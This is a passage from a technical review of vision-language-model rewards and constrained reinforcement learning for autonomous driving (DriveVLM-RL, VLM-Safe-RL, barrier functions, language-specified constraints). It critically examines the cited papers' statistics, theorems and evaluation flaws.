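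The second path starts with YOLOv8, a fast object detector, which searches the front camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal, including dogs and giraffes. If it finds any of these, the gate $q$ is 1 and Qwen3-VL, a generative model with four billion parameters, writes a risk description $d$ from the last few frames. Otherwise $q$ is 0.

$$R_{\text{dynamic}} = q\left(\tfrac12 \,\text{sim}(v^{\text{cam}}, g) - \tfrac12 \,\text{sim}(v^{\text{cam}}, d)\right)$$

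Here $v^{\text{cam}}$ and $g$ are the embeddings of the camera image and the success text. Qwen3-VL receives several frames, so it can distinguish a crossing pedestrian from one standing still. CLIP then scores only the latest frame, so motion affects the reward only through the wording of the descriptions.

Qwen3-VL has a list of ten descriptions to guide it, such as "A cyclist is crossing the road ahead". According to the main text, it can also write new ones, but the instructions in the appendix require it to copy exactly one from the list, and the software searches its answer for a listed sentence. In the appendix version, the answer is easier to check than free writing, but the system can't describe a danger that isn't on the list.

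The last description on the list is "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles". The formula subtracts its similarity as if it described a risk, but it means nearly the same as the success text, so the two terms should roughly cancel.

The system adds the two scores, then clips and rescales the sum as VLM-RL does. With the paper's example limits of −0.1 and 0.2, a sum between them becomes $c = (R_{\text{static}} + R_{\text{dynamic}} + 0.1)/0.3$. As in VLM-RL, $c$ sets the target speed, and the system multiplies the speed term by the other driving measurements. If the agent collides, it receives a large penalty instead.

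### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a car with a maximum speed of 30 km/h is driving down a clear street. Using invented similarities, the overhead picture scores 0.30 against the success text and 0.14 against the failure text, so the static score is 0.08. The detector finds nobody. The rescaled score is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6, so the target speed is 18 km/h.

Now a pedestrian steps off the pavement. The overhead image barely changes, and neither fixed text mentions pedestrians, so the static score stays at 0.08. The detector finds a person, and Qwen3-VL selects "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". The camera image scores 0.16 against the success text and 0.34 against the pedestrian text, which gives a dynamic score of −0.09. The two scores add up to −0.01, which rescales to 0.3.

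| | Clear street | Pedestrian detected | Pedestrian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static score | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Dynamic score | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Target speed (km/h) | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Speed term at 18 km/h | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Speed term at 9 km/h | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The new text reverses which speed earns more. Without it, a car that brakes for the pedestrian loses 0.3 of the speed term.

In DriveMind, a new pair of texts with the same scores would lower the text term from 0.08 to −0.09, whether or not the car brakes at that step. Braking would increase the reward mainly through its later effects, such as preventing a crash.

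The example uses large differences in similarity. Its limits are 0.3 apart, while VLM-RL's were only 0.03 apart. Wider limits make the target speed less sensitive to noise, but also less sensitive to the text. If the new description lowered the sum by only 0.01, the target speed would fall by 1 km/h.

### Results among pedestrians and cyclists

The researchers retrained 11 rival methods in the mixed traffic of Town 2 and tested each on ten routes with three seeds. The table shows five of the results. Chen-SAC's reward is a hand-written sum of terms for speed, lane position, steering and collisions.

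| Reward | Routes completed | Collisions per test episode | Collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | 0% | 0.07 | 1.52 |
| ChatScene, trained with PPO | 40% ± 10 | 0.60 | 6.05 |
| Chen-SAC | 50% ± 10 | 0.50 | 16.04 |
| VLM-RL | 40% ± 0 | 0.10 | 10.09 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% ± 15 | 0.20 | 1.75 |

DriveVLM-RL completed about 17 of 30 routes and VLM-RL 12. If the routes were independent trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. Chen-SAC was only two routes behind, though it crashed far more often.

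In these tests, DriveVLM-RL's car collided twice as often as VLM-RL's, although the abstract claims better collision avoidance. It drove further, 187 metres per episode against 138, but the extra distance doesn't fully explain the higher collision rate. The main safety result is that its collisions happened at much lower speeds, but this is based on only about six crashes for DriveVLM-RL and three for VLM-RL. The spread across seeds suggests that one DriveVLM-RL car never crashed, one crashed once and the third crashed on five of its ten routes.

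The training figures are also mixed. DriveVLM-RL's car collided in 19% of episodes and VLM-RL's in 41%, but their collision rates per kilometre were about equal, at 1.6 and 1.5. In four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL completed 6% of routes on average, compared with 7% for VLM-RL and 14% for ChatScene. DriveVLM-RL again had the lowest collision speed in every town.

The experiment without a collision penalty tests the written descriptions more directly. DriveVLM-RL's car hit pedestrians and riders 476 times during training, compared with 608 times for VLM-RL's. Naming pedestrians may have helped, but the standard deviation across DriveVLM-RL's three seeds was 176, larger than the difference between the two methods. The car also had not learned to avoid these collisions reliably, since they still occurred in 27% of its episodes at the end of training, compared with 34% for VLM-RL.

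The ablations used one training run per version. When the second path used overhead pictures instead of camera images, the car completed 43% of routes. When the detector was removed and Qwen3-VL described every frame, the car completed 30% of routes and collided in half of its test episodes. No version removed only the second path, so VLM-RL is again the nearest comparison with fixed texts.

The most surprising version used the text scores as its only reward. It completed 40% of routes, as many as VLM-RL, whereas cars trained on earlier text-only rewards completed none. The researchers say that this car could collect reward by staying almost still, but it averaged 14 km/h, hardly less than the full system. It isn't obvious why a text-only reward led it to drive at all. If the result holds over more seeds, it would be the best evidence so far that a car can learn to drive from text scores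 alone.

A larger language model made little difference. The success rate was 43% with a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 57% with the standard version and 60% with an eight-billion-parameter version. The smallest and largest versions had one training run each.

The system used three graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each, one of them reserved for Qwen3-VL. The detector takes about 0.02 seconds per frame, while Qwen3-VL produces roughly one annotation per second. The system stores the frames and fills in the rewards later so that the simulator doesn't have to wait. Each description is therefore matched to the frames it describes, unlike DriveMind's delayed texts.

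In four sample recordings, the detector triggered calls to Qwen3-VL on 11% to 66% of frames, depending on the recording, and about 46% overall. If 46% of frames needed a call and Qwen3-VL handled one call per second, 100,000 frames would need about 13 hours of annotation. The paper doesn't give the total training time.

### Invented dangers

A generative model can describe a danger that isn't there. DriveVLM-RL gives the example "A vehicle might suddenly appear" for a clear road, and attributes the poor result without the detector to such texts and to the longer queue of frames waiting for a description. The ablation changed both at once, so it can't show how much harm the false descriptions did. The example sentence is not among the ten listed descriptions, so the list may not have restricted the model as tightly as the appendix suggests.

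CLIP should reduce the effect of some of these mistakes. If the text describes a pedestrian and the picture shows an empty street, the similarity should be low, so the reward falls only slightly. This works less well when the false text names objects that are in the picture. For example, "Car ahead brakes suddenly" will partly match almost any picture with a car in front.

A false text also lasts longer in DriveMind, because each text stays in use until the next unfamiliar scene. At one new text per 100 steps, a single mistake affects about 100 rewards. Neither paper reports how often its model described a danger that did not exist.

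### Dangers that never reach the writer

DriveVLM-RL's detector ignores everything outside its 11 classes. The list of descriptions includes "A construction zone is ahead" and "An obstacle is on the road", but under the paper's definition, Qwen3-VL can choose them only when a person, cycle or animal is also in view. In a demonstration with a real car, however, the gate opens for an obstacle. Either the detector mistook the obstacle for a listed class or the demonstration used a different rule.

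The detector can also miss things it should find. The researchers compared three sizes of YOLOv8 and chose the middle one because the smallest overlooked a distant pedestrian and mistook a fire hydrant for a person. In the busiest recording, the middle size triggered a call to Qwen3-VL on 66% of frames and the largest on 71%. There are no labels showing who was really there, so the extra calls could come from pedestrians that the middle size missed or from objects that the largest mistook for people. The paper describes the detector's recall, the share of real dangers it finds, as high but gives no figure.

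It does offer a theorem that the gate preserves information about danger. With recall $\rho$ and $R$ as the score that Qwen3-VL's description would produce, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[q R] \ge \rho\, \mathbb{E}[R]$$

The theorem assumes that $R$ is never negative in dangerous states, but the dynamic score is meant to be negative there, and it is in the paper's own plots. With negative scores, the inequality limits how strong the warning can be after gating, whereas the researchers want to guarantee a minimum strength. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and the average score in dangerous states is −0.09, the theorem guarantees that the average after gating is at least −0.081. The gated warning is therefore at most 90% as strong as the original, and the theorem allows it to be much weaker.

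DriveMind's novelty test misses different dangers, because a dangerous scene can be familiar. A pedestrian at a junction the car has seen many times may not change the embedding enough to trigger a new text. Slow changes are also a problem, as the researchers acknowledge, but how serious it is depends on a detail the paper describes in two ways. If the store always holds the latest frames, each frame resembles the one before it, and a hazard that approaches gradually may never trigger a new text. If the store changes only when a new text is written, the differences build up until they cross the threshold.

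The reward can fail even when the description is correct. *Vision and Language* (2026), a study of CLIP as a hazard detector for driving, suggests that CLIP may miss small hazards when it shrinks the image, and so classify a dangerous frame as normal. Both driving systems give CLIP images of 224 by 224 pixels. A detector working on the original camera image could find a distant cyclist and Qwen3-VL could describe the cyclist correctly, but the reward would hardly change because CLIP can't recognize the cyclist in the smaller image.

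### When the reward changes its meaning

The same picture always gets the same score when the texts are fixed, but with generated texts the score can change even though the danger has not. One reason is that if a new pair of texts is twice as far apart, the same movement along the line between them changes the contrasting reward twice as much.

*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) found this kind of dependence in a frozen CLIP safety score. Tetteh and Fleming applied the score to drives by policies that had never received it, and compared moments before a collision with geometrically similar moments that didn't lead to one. They also varied the captions, the encoder and the camera view. The score mainly followed how closely an image resembled the general scene shared by all the captions, and it changed with the distance between captions and with the view. Their captions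 were not generated during training, but a system that keeps replacing its texts would face the same effect. DriveVLM-RL also adds scores from two camera views as if they were on the same scale.

In DriveMind, SmolVLM also keeps learning, so it may describe the same junction differently at the start and end of training. The agent learns from stored experience, at least the last 50,000 steps, with each reward computed from the texts in use at the time. Because the policy doesn't receive those texts, two nearly identical observations can carry different rewards for a reason the agent can't detect, and it can only learn the average of those rewards.

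The DriveVLM-RL reward is less likely to shift because the models stay frozen and a fixed pair of texts remains part of it throughout. Neither paper measures how much the reward shifts. Researchers could easily check by setting aside a few hundred labelled scenes and scoring them at regular intervals during training, using the texts the system would use at that point. If the dangerous scenes stopped scoring below the safe ones, the reward would no longer be working as intended.

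## Using the failure score as a reward or as a constraint

Most of the rewards described so far combine danger and progress in one number, and LORD's stationary car showed that the two are hard to balance. Constrained learning instead measures harm separately from the reward and sets a limit on it.

In VLM-Safe-RL, Tetteh and Fleming added CLIP scores to this kind of training and tested whether the scores could warn of a crash. Episodes with a very high safety cost became rarer in one traffic setting and more common in another. Because of the formula used, the failure score had almost no effect on the constraint.

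### A price or a budget

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent two numbers at each step, a reward and a cost. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ over an episode, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The aim is to find

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the budget. On the race track that Tetteh and Fleming used, called FormulaOne, each step in contact with a barrier costs 1 and the budget is 25 per episode.

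The simpler alternative is to maximise $J_R - wJ_C$, where $w$ is a fixed weight. The table shows what three invented policies would score at different weights.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Price 0.5 | Price 1.5 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 60 | 20 | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Fast | 100 | 60 | 70 | 10 | −140 |

The fast policy wins at a penalty weight of 0.5, the careful one at 1.5 and the parked one at 4. A designer who wants the careful policy needs a weight between 1 and 3, but can't work out that range before knowing what returns and failure scores are achievable. The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward, so if every reward doubled, the fast policy would win at 1.5. A limit of 25 on the failure score excludes the fast policy whatever the reward scale, and leaves the careful one as the best option.

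PPO-Lagrangian, the method that Tetteh and Fleming built on, searches for the price during training. The price is called the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. In its basic form, the update after each round of training is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, the step size $\eta$ is 0.01 and the latest episodes have an average cost of 40. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.65, so each unit of cost now subtracts 0.65 from the reward. If the average cost then falls to 20, the multiplier drops to 0.60.

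A budget on expected cost still allows rare disasters. A car that drives nine episodes with zero cost and a tenth with a cost of 240 averages 24, which is within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also count catastrophic episodes, defined as those with a cost above 100.

The method also does not guarantee that the trained policy meets the budget. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, average training cost ended between 30 and 52 in every setting, with or without CLIP. A policy that keeps the car parked, however, meets any budget as long as nothing hits the car.

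### Separate paths for success and failure

VLM-Safe-RL uses four success texts and four failure texts for each simulator. One of the MetaDrive failure texts is "the car is about to crash into another vehicle", and one of the success texts is "the car is making safe forward progress along the road". The system averages the picture's cosine similarity over each group, which gives $u^+$ for success and $u^-$ for failure, and rescales both averages to run from 0 to 1:

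$$r^{\text{vlm}} = \frac{u^+ + 1}{2}, \qquad c^{\text{vlm}} = \frac{u^- + 1}{2}$$

The contrasting reward would subtract one similarity from the other. VLM-Safe-RL keeps them apart because they have different uses. The success score adds a bonus of $0.1\,\kappa\, r^{\text{vlm}}$ to the task reward at every step. The failure score affects the multiplier. The system averages it over an epoch of 20,000 steps and adds it to the excess cost:

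$$g = (J_C - d) + \eta_2\,(\bar c^{\text{vlm}} - \tau)$$

The multiplier rises when $g$ is positive and falls when it is negative. The weight $\eta_2$ is 0.01 in the main runs, and the reference level $\tau$ is 0.5. The simulator still supplies the cost itself.

The factor $\kappa$ in the bonus is a confidence gate, meant to reduce the bonus when CLIP can't tell which group of texts fits better. It depends on the margin $m = u^+ - u^-$:

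$$\kappa = \big|\,2\sigma(s(m - c)) - 1\,\big|$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and the default settings are $s = 100$ and $c = 0$. Because of the absolute value, a large margin opens the gate whether it is positive or negative. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Scene | Success similarity | Failure similarity | Gate | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles success | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.057 |
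| Ambiguous | 0.255 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| Resembles failure | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.056 |

A scene that clearly matches the failure texts earns almost the same bonus as one that clearly matches the success texts, and more than three times as much as an ambiguous one. Tetteh and Fleming note that the gate measures confidence, not safety.

With the default settings this may rarely have mattered, since the margin was positive in all 2,400 frames the researchers sampled from their evaluation videos. For some FormulaOne runs, however, they set $c$ to the median margin from a random policy, so frames with unusually low margins, which contact with a barrier tends to produce, also opened the gate. In a diagnostic on the L1 version of the track, a contact frame with the median margin would get a gate value of about 0.65, while a typical contact-free frame would get about 0.01. The agent would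 then earn most of its bonus where the failure texts matched relatively well, including in collisions. The gate settings in this diagnostic came from its own frames, so the values during training will have differed.

### Why an average over an epoch can't warn of a crash

If the multiplier settles at a positive value, $g$ must be zero on average. Solving for the cost gives

$$J_C = d + \eta_2\,(\tau - \bar c^{\text{vlm}})$$

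The failure score therefore only shifts the budget. Its average on L2, the hardest version of the track, was 0.624, so the shift is 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.624), or about −0.0012, which makes the effective budget 24.9988 instead of 25. To make up the difference, a car would have to avoid one step of contact in roughly 800 episodes.

The reference level of 0.5 is part of the problem. A rescaled score of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of zero, and CLIP's similarities stayed well above that. Over about 180,000 steps in one set of test drives, the failure score had a standard deviation of 0.0065 and never fell below 0.594, so the added term was nearly constant and always had the same sign. A designer could raise $\eta_2$ to about 8 to tighten the budget by a full unit, but it would be easier to lower the budget directly from 25 to 24.

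A better detector would not fix this. A perfect one, which outputs 1 during contact and 0 otherwise, would average $J_C/1000$ over 1,000-step episodes, which adds no information beyond what the multiplier already uses. At a cost of 25, the average would be 0.025, far below the reference level, so the budget would loosen slightly, to about 25.005.

Averaging the scores discards their timing, so the warning would be lost even if the detector predicted every crash two seconds ahead. The same number of high scores would give the same update whether they came before the crashes, after them or at random. The update also comes too late, after the epoch ends, and changes the weight on cost in every state at once, so it can't teach the agent to brake at a particular corner. For the agent to learn that, the score has to enter the reward or cost of the step at which the danger appears.

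Tetteh and Fleming used their training logs to replay the multiplier updates from 189 runs without the failure score. Removing the score never changed the multiplier by more than 0.00036. Their software uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step, so the size of the excess cost matters less than in the basic formula. For example, first-epoch excesses of 45 and 150 both moved the multiplier from 0.001 to 0.036. A small extra term could make a large difference to that first step only by changing the sign of the total, which the failure score never did in any epoch where the cost differed from the budget.

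Adding the raw failure score to the cost at every step would preserve its timing, but the cost would grow even when nothing went wrong. For example, a score of about 0.62 with a weight of 0.5 would add 310 to the cost of a normal 1,000-step episode, so no policy could meet a budget of 25. The designer would first have to subtract the score's usual level or apply a threshold.

### Does the score rise before contact?

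Tetteh and Fleming checked whether there was any warning to preserve, using 180 test episodes on L2 from each of two sets of policies. One set was trained with CLIP and the other without, with three training seeds per set. For every step without contact, they checked whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longest horizon is 1.6 seconds at 25 steps per second.

They measured the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen step before contact has a higher score than a randomly chosen step with no contact ahead. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give. They calculated it for the raw scores and again after standardising the scores within each episode to remove differences between episodes.

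| Signal | AUC within episodes | Raw AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure score | 0.348–0.462 | 0.199–0.452 |
| Margin | 0.356–0.493 | 0.173–0.320 |
| Success score | 0.322–0.465 | 0.149–0.398 |
| Gate | 0.371–0.497 | 0.172–0.320 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.512–0.614 | same |

All 96 AUCs for the CLIP signals were below 0.5, so the failure score tended to be lower before contact than at other times. A reward equal to the negative of this score would have risen as the car approached a barrier. The score's correlation with cost was almost the same from 10 steps before to 20 steps after, so the score did not lag behind the contact.

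The success score and the margin are harder to interpret because both fell as danger approached, as a useful success score should. When a lower margin is treated as the warning, its AUCs within episodes are 0.507 to 0.644, which overlap with those from counting steps. The pictures may contain a weak warning that a contrasting reward could use. But similarity to the failure texts also fell, which suggests that CLIP's scores mostly reflected the picture looking less like an ordinary racing scene. That would fit the later finding in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* that such scores follow general resemblance to the scene the captions share.

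CLIP responded more clearly once contact had begun. On L1, the negated margin separated contact frames from the rest with an AUC of 0.87, though only 83 of the 25,000 frames showed contact. Lead time has not been tested in MetaDrive, so the result does not rule out a warning before contact in ordinary traffic, where a car ahead may be visible for longer.

### Fewer catastrophes in one setting, more in another

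MetaDrive's Easy, Medium and Hard settings have progressively denser traffic and larger maps. In Bullet, a separate simulator, a car must reach a goal in a room with puddles and a moving box. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian with and without the CLIP additions. Each trained policy drove 50 episodes in MetaDrive and 200 in Bullet, and the intervals account for variation between training seeds.

| Setting | Seeds per method | Catastrophic episodes without CLIP | With CLIP | Difference in points (95% interval) |
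|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (5.3 to 35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to 14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 3 at each of two training lengths | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to 1.9) |

On Hard, nine of the ten seeds had fewer catastrophes with CLIP. On Easy, all three seeds had more, and the researchers have not found the cause. Three seeds are too few for an exact test to reach the usual 5% significance level, but the Easy result is still a serious reason not to claim that CLIP improves safety in general.

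The improvement on Hard is also less certain than its interval suggests. Tetteh and Fleming trained five more policies with the same configuration, and 27.6% of their episodes were catastrophic, compared with 19.4% for the original ten. The average over all 15 is about 22%, which is still below 31.6%, but the true improvement could easily be smaller than 12 points.

The wording of the texts made little difference. With only "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", 22.2% of Hard episodes were catastrophic, compared with 20.4% for a more specific set of texts. If the improvement came from recognising particular dangers, we would expect the vague pair to do clearly worse, since neither sentence describes a specific scene.

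The agent may instead have responded to the bonus as if it were a constant. On Hard, the gate's median value was between 0.90 and 0.98 in the sampled videos, and the success score was about 0.62 in the only run where the paper reports it. The bonus would then be close to 0.06 at most steps, whatever the car was doing. Training policies with a constant bonus of that size would test this, but the study does not include this comparison.

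### Low cost and low activity

A constant bonus gives a car the same reward for standing still as for driving, so it doesn't discourage passivity. On Hard, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. These episodes came mainly from two of the ten training seeds.

By a rough calculation, passivity could explain about half of the improvement. Each method drove 500 episodes, of which 158 were catastrophic without CLIP and 97 with it, a gap of 12 percentage points. If we exclude the quiet episodes, the rates are 158 out of 474 (33%) without CLIP and 97 out of 357 (27%) with it, a gap of 6 points. This correction is imprecise because some of the quiet episodes may reflect good judgement in difficult traffic.

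Return on Hard improved from −653 to −468, but this is little separate evidence of progress because return in this simulator almost entirely reflected how much cost the car avoided. Across 36 MetaDrive runs, the correlation between return and cost was −0.995.

FormulaOne shows the link between cost and movement more directly. The table gives averages from 50 episodes per run on L2, with distance in the simulator's units. CPO is another constrained method.

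| Policy | Runs | Distance | Cost | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 3 | 5.69 | 342 | 68.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no CLIP | 3 | 3.47 | 86 | 19.3% |
| CPO, no CLIP | 3 | 2.23 | 39 | 10.0% |
| VLM-Safe-RL, no gate | 3 | 2.14 | 23 | 7.3% |
| VLM-Safe-RL, calibrated gate | 5 | 2.31 | 16 | 4.4% |

VLM-Safe-RL's apparent advantage in the table may partly reflect distance, because the PPO policies travelled more than twice as far. None of the cars finished any of the seven stages. Distance does not fully explain the differences in cost, though. The last three policies covered similar distances at different costs, and the correlation between distance and cost within individual episodes was only 0.38.

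The result also depends on the baseline. The PPO-Lagrangian policies in the table used fewer updates per epoch than VLM-Safe-RL. Two further PPO-Lagrangian runs with matching settings had an average cost of 11 in a separate evaluation, while VLM-Safe-RL with the calibrated gate had 22. This reverses the comparison in the table, though two runs are too few to establish which method has the lower cost.

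### An earlier claim of anticipation

Three months before this study, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same system. It presents VLM-Safe-RL as a way to make constrained learning anticipate collisions. It uses the same separate paths, gate and simulators, and similar texts, including the identical failure text "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The September study largely reinterprets that evidence and adds tests that the June paper lacked.

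The June argument that the failure score rises before costs occur starts from a plot of one FormulaOne episode, in which the score rises several steps before the simulator records a cost. A single episode can look like this by chance, and the pattern did not hold over the 360 episodes in the September test.

*Seeing Before Colliding* also reports that the multiplier rises noticeably faster when its update includes the failure score. In the September paper, the average multipliers with and without the score differ by at most 0.029, and neither is consistently higher across seeds. Both papers give the same training costs, 40.2 with the score in the update and 40.7 without it. In June the researchers called this difference a small consistent improvement, but in September they reported a permutation test with p = 0.50, which is no evidence of an effect.

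In the June paper's main race-track result, only VLM-Safe-RL combined a substantial return with a cost within the budget. Its average return on L2 was 31.8, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO without CLIP had returns below 1. But the logged return included the CLIP bonus. With a success score of about 0.62, a weight of 0.1 and an open gate, an agent receives a bonus of about 62 over 1,000 steps without doing anything in particular. When Tetteh and Fleming later tested the same kind of policy without the bonus, its return was 0.06.

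In traffic, the June paper found its strongest result on Medium, where catastrophic episodes fell from 41% to 26%, with almost no change on Hard. It attributed the difference to how visible the danger was, since the camera shows merging cars on Medium several steps in advance. The September results show the opposite pattern, with no detectable change on Medium and an improvement on Hard, so the June paper's explanation was for a difference that did not recur.

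The tests on Medium also used roads from the training pool. MetaDrive divides the requested scenario number by the size of the pool and uses the remainder. The researchers noticed that with a pool of 100, their test numbers 10,000 to 10,019 became scenarios 0 to 19. They enlarged the pool to 10,000 and described the test scenarios as unseen, but those numbers still leave remainders of 0 to 19. The September paper acknowledges the overlap. It also attributes the 41% and 26% to the old pool of 100, whereas the June paper attributes them to the enlarged pool.

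The September evaluation used newly trained policies, more episodes, fixed traffic and a fresh copy of the simulator for each episode. Because these all changed together, it is impossible to tell which one removed the improvement on Medium. The later paper is the better source because it tests the anticipation claim directly and reports the results that count against its own method.

### Predicted futures and barrier functions

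A score that rises only at contact can give an earlier warning if it is applied to a prediction. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on VLM-RL, do something like this in *VLM-SAFE*. As Tetteh and Fleming describe it, the system learns to drive offline, meaning from recorded data, and applies VLM guidance to futures generated by a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. A crash in a predicted frame could lower the value of an action before the car takes it. For this to work, the world model has to predict the crash, and the VLM has to recognise it in a generated scene that may look unlike its training pictures.

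Another way is to calculate the danger from distances. A control barrier function $h$ is positive or zero in a chosen set of safe states, and a controller may use only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Let $h$ be the distance to the car ahead beyond a minimum gap, and let $\alpha$ be 0.25 per second. The gap may shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha h$, which is 5 metres per second when $h$ is 20 metres, 1 metre per second when $h$ is 4 metres, and zero at the minimum gap. The car has to slow down well before contact, whether or not the scene looks dangerous.

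*Physics-Informed Reward Framework for Vision-Language Driven Safe Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines such a function with CLIP in the CARLA simulator. The method uses the two texts from VLM-RL to judge the overhead picture, and the single word "car" to locate other vehicles in it. It calculates the gap to the car ahead from that car's position. A standard car-following formula and the barrier function then determine how the controlled car should accelerate, and part of the reward depends on how closely the car's speed matches the desired speed.

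Models like CLIP are better at recognising objects than at judging how they relate, as the tests of word order and relations showed. Here CLIP is used only to find the cars, and arithmetic determines whether they are too close.

Yang, Feng and colleagues measured success on ten preset routes in dense traffic while varying $\alpha$. The car succeeded 94% of the time at $\alpha = 0.25$, 91% at 0.1 and 87% at 10. At 10, the limit is so loose that the barrier function no longer affects the desired acceleration, so 87% is effectively the success rate without it. The barrier function therefore adds about seven points at its best setting.

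The paper also proves that a car stays safe if it starts in the safe set and always obeys the barrier condition. The trained policy has no such guarantee, because the reward only encourages it to follow the desired speed. The guarantee would also require an accurate measurement of the gap, because an error in locating the car ahead would make the limit too loose or too strict.

The text-based reward gave an early warning in one of three plotted scenes, a side collision, where it fell as the other vehicle approached. Tetteh and Fleming had found no such warning on their race track. When the car drifted off the road, the reward dropped only after the deviation had become critical. In a scene with several vehicles close ahead, the reward stayed at zero, and the penalty for short distances was also flat. Only the speed term changed, rising as the car slowed to a stop with a safe gap.

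## Predicting violations of written prohibitions

A barrier function only covers a rule already written as a formula. Another approach is to train a model that takes a prohibition in ordinary words and predicts whether the agent has broken it. The prediction replaces the simulator's cost in constrained training, so a designer can add a rule by writing a sentence instead of a cost function.

Such a model can also cover rules that depend on the past, such as "do not touch water more than twice". An agent that steps into water three times breaks this rule only on the third step. If the three pictures are identical, a similarity score for a single picture would penalise all three steps or none of them. Three systems from 2020 to 2024 handle this rule in different ways.

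### Forbidden squares and a visit count

Yang and colleagues built Hazard-World, a benchmark with a grid world and a simulated robot. In the grid, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a 13-by-13 map that also contains lava, water and grass. It sees only a 7-by-7 area around it. Online workers wrote 984 prohibitions for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. The researchers gave each worker the facts of a rule, such as the dangerous object and the permitted number of visits, and the worker put them into words. One worker wrote, "You can get in lava, but only once."

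The interpreter, the network that processes these texts, outputs a mask of the forbidden squares in view and a budget, the number of visits the text allows. Each output has its own loss:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\,\text{mean}\big[y \log \hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{budget}} = (h - \hat h)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a forbidden square and 0 for any other, $\hat y$ is the predicted probability that the square is forbidden, and $h$ and $\hat h$ are the true and predicted budgets. To get the labels, the researchers ran a random policy for about 5,000 episodes and recorded the violations. They then froze the interpreter before training the policy, because a policy trained alongside an unfinished interpreter learns from wrong masks.

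For the water rule, the mask should mark every water square and the budget should be 2. A simple program adds 1 to a count whenever the agent enters a marked square, then gives the policy a second map in which each marked square holds the count minus the budget. That value starts at −2 and reaches 1 after the third touch, so the policy can treat the same square differently on each visit. A rule about order, such as "no grass after water", needs a learned memory, so a recurrent network stores the visited squares. The mask should start marking grass once the agent has touched water.

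The training constraint is looser than the written prohibition because it limits only the average cost. An agent that touches water four times in half of its episodes and never in the rest satisfies the constraint but breaks the prohibition half the time. The study measures violations by how much the average cost exceeds the budget, so this agent would score zero.

The researchers tested the agents on new maps, with 197 unseen texts for the grid. They also changed the reward for the key from 3 to −3, so the agent had to learn a new task under familiar kinds of rules. The main baseline was a single network that combined the text and the view without a mask or budget. Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward of the baselines and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. These are the best cases from bar charts without error bars, so they are weak evidence of the typical gain. In the robot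 version, an agent that acted at random also had few violations, because it barely moved.

### One step at a time

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues use two language models instead of an interpreter trained on penalties. GPT-3.5 first condenses the prohibition, which may be long or vague. A program describes the agent's current step in words by filling in templates. Sentence-BERT, the type of encoder that LORD used for text, then embeds the condensed rule and the description as $u$ and $v$, and the predicted cost is

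$$\hat c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(u, v) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 in the robot task. The comparison works only if "do not touch water" lies close to a description of an agent touching water. An encoder that largely ignores "not" therefore helps, unless GPT-3.5 has already removed the word.

The researchers fine-tune the encoder on pairs of rules with the loss $\tfrac12(Y - \text{sim})^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 otherwise. This trains the encoder to recognize which rules are alike, but the training data never pairs a rule with a description of the agent's behavior. Even so, fine-tuning raised recall, the share of true violations caught, from 87% to 98% in one grid layout. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 87% to 90%.

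Lou and colleagues trained agents in a version of the Hazard-World grid and in SafetyGoal, where a robot drives to a target among hazards. They used 20 rules per task and four seeds per method. Agents trained on predicted costs were about as safe as agents trained with the same algorithm on true costs, and in some tasks safer, which the researchers attribute to false alarms about risky but permitted actions. On a map full of lava with one safe path, the agent broke its rule 3.2 times per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 times without it.

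Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether each step broke the rule produced the worst agents. GPT-4 caught far more violations than GPT-3.5, but agents trained on its judgments still earned less than those trained with the similarity threshold. Both models are old, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well a 2026 language model could judge violations.

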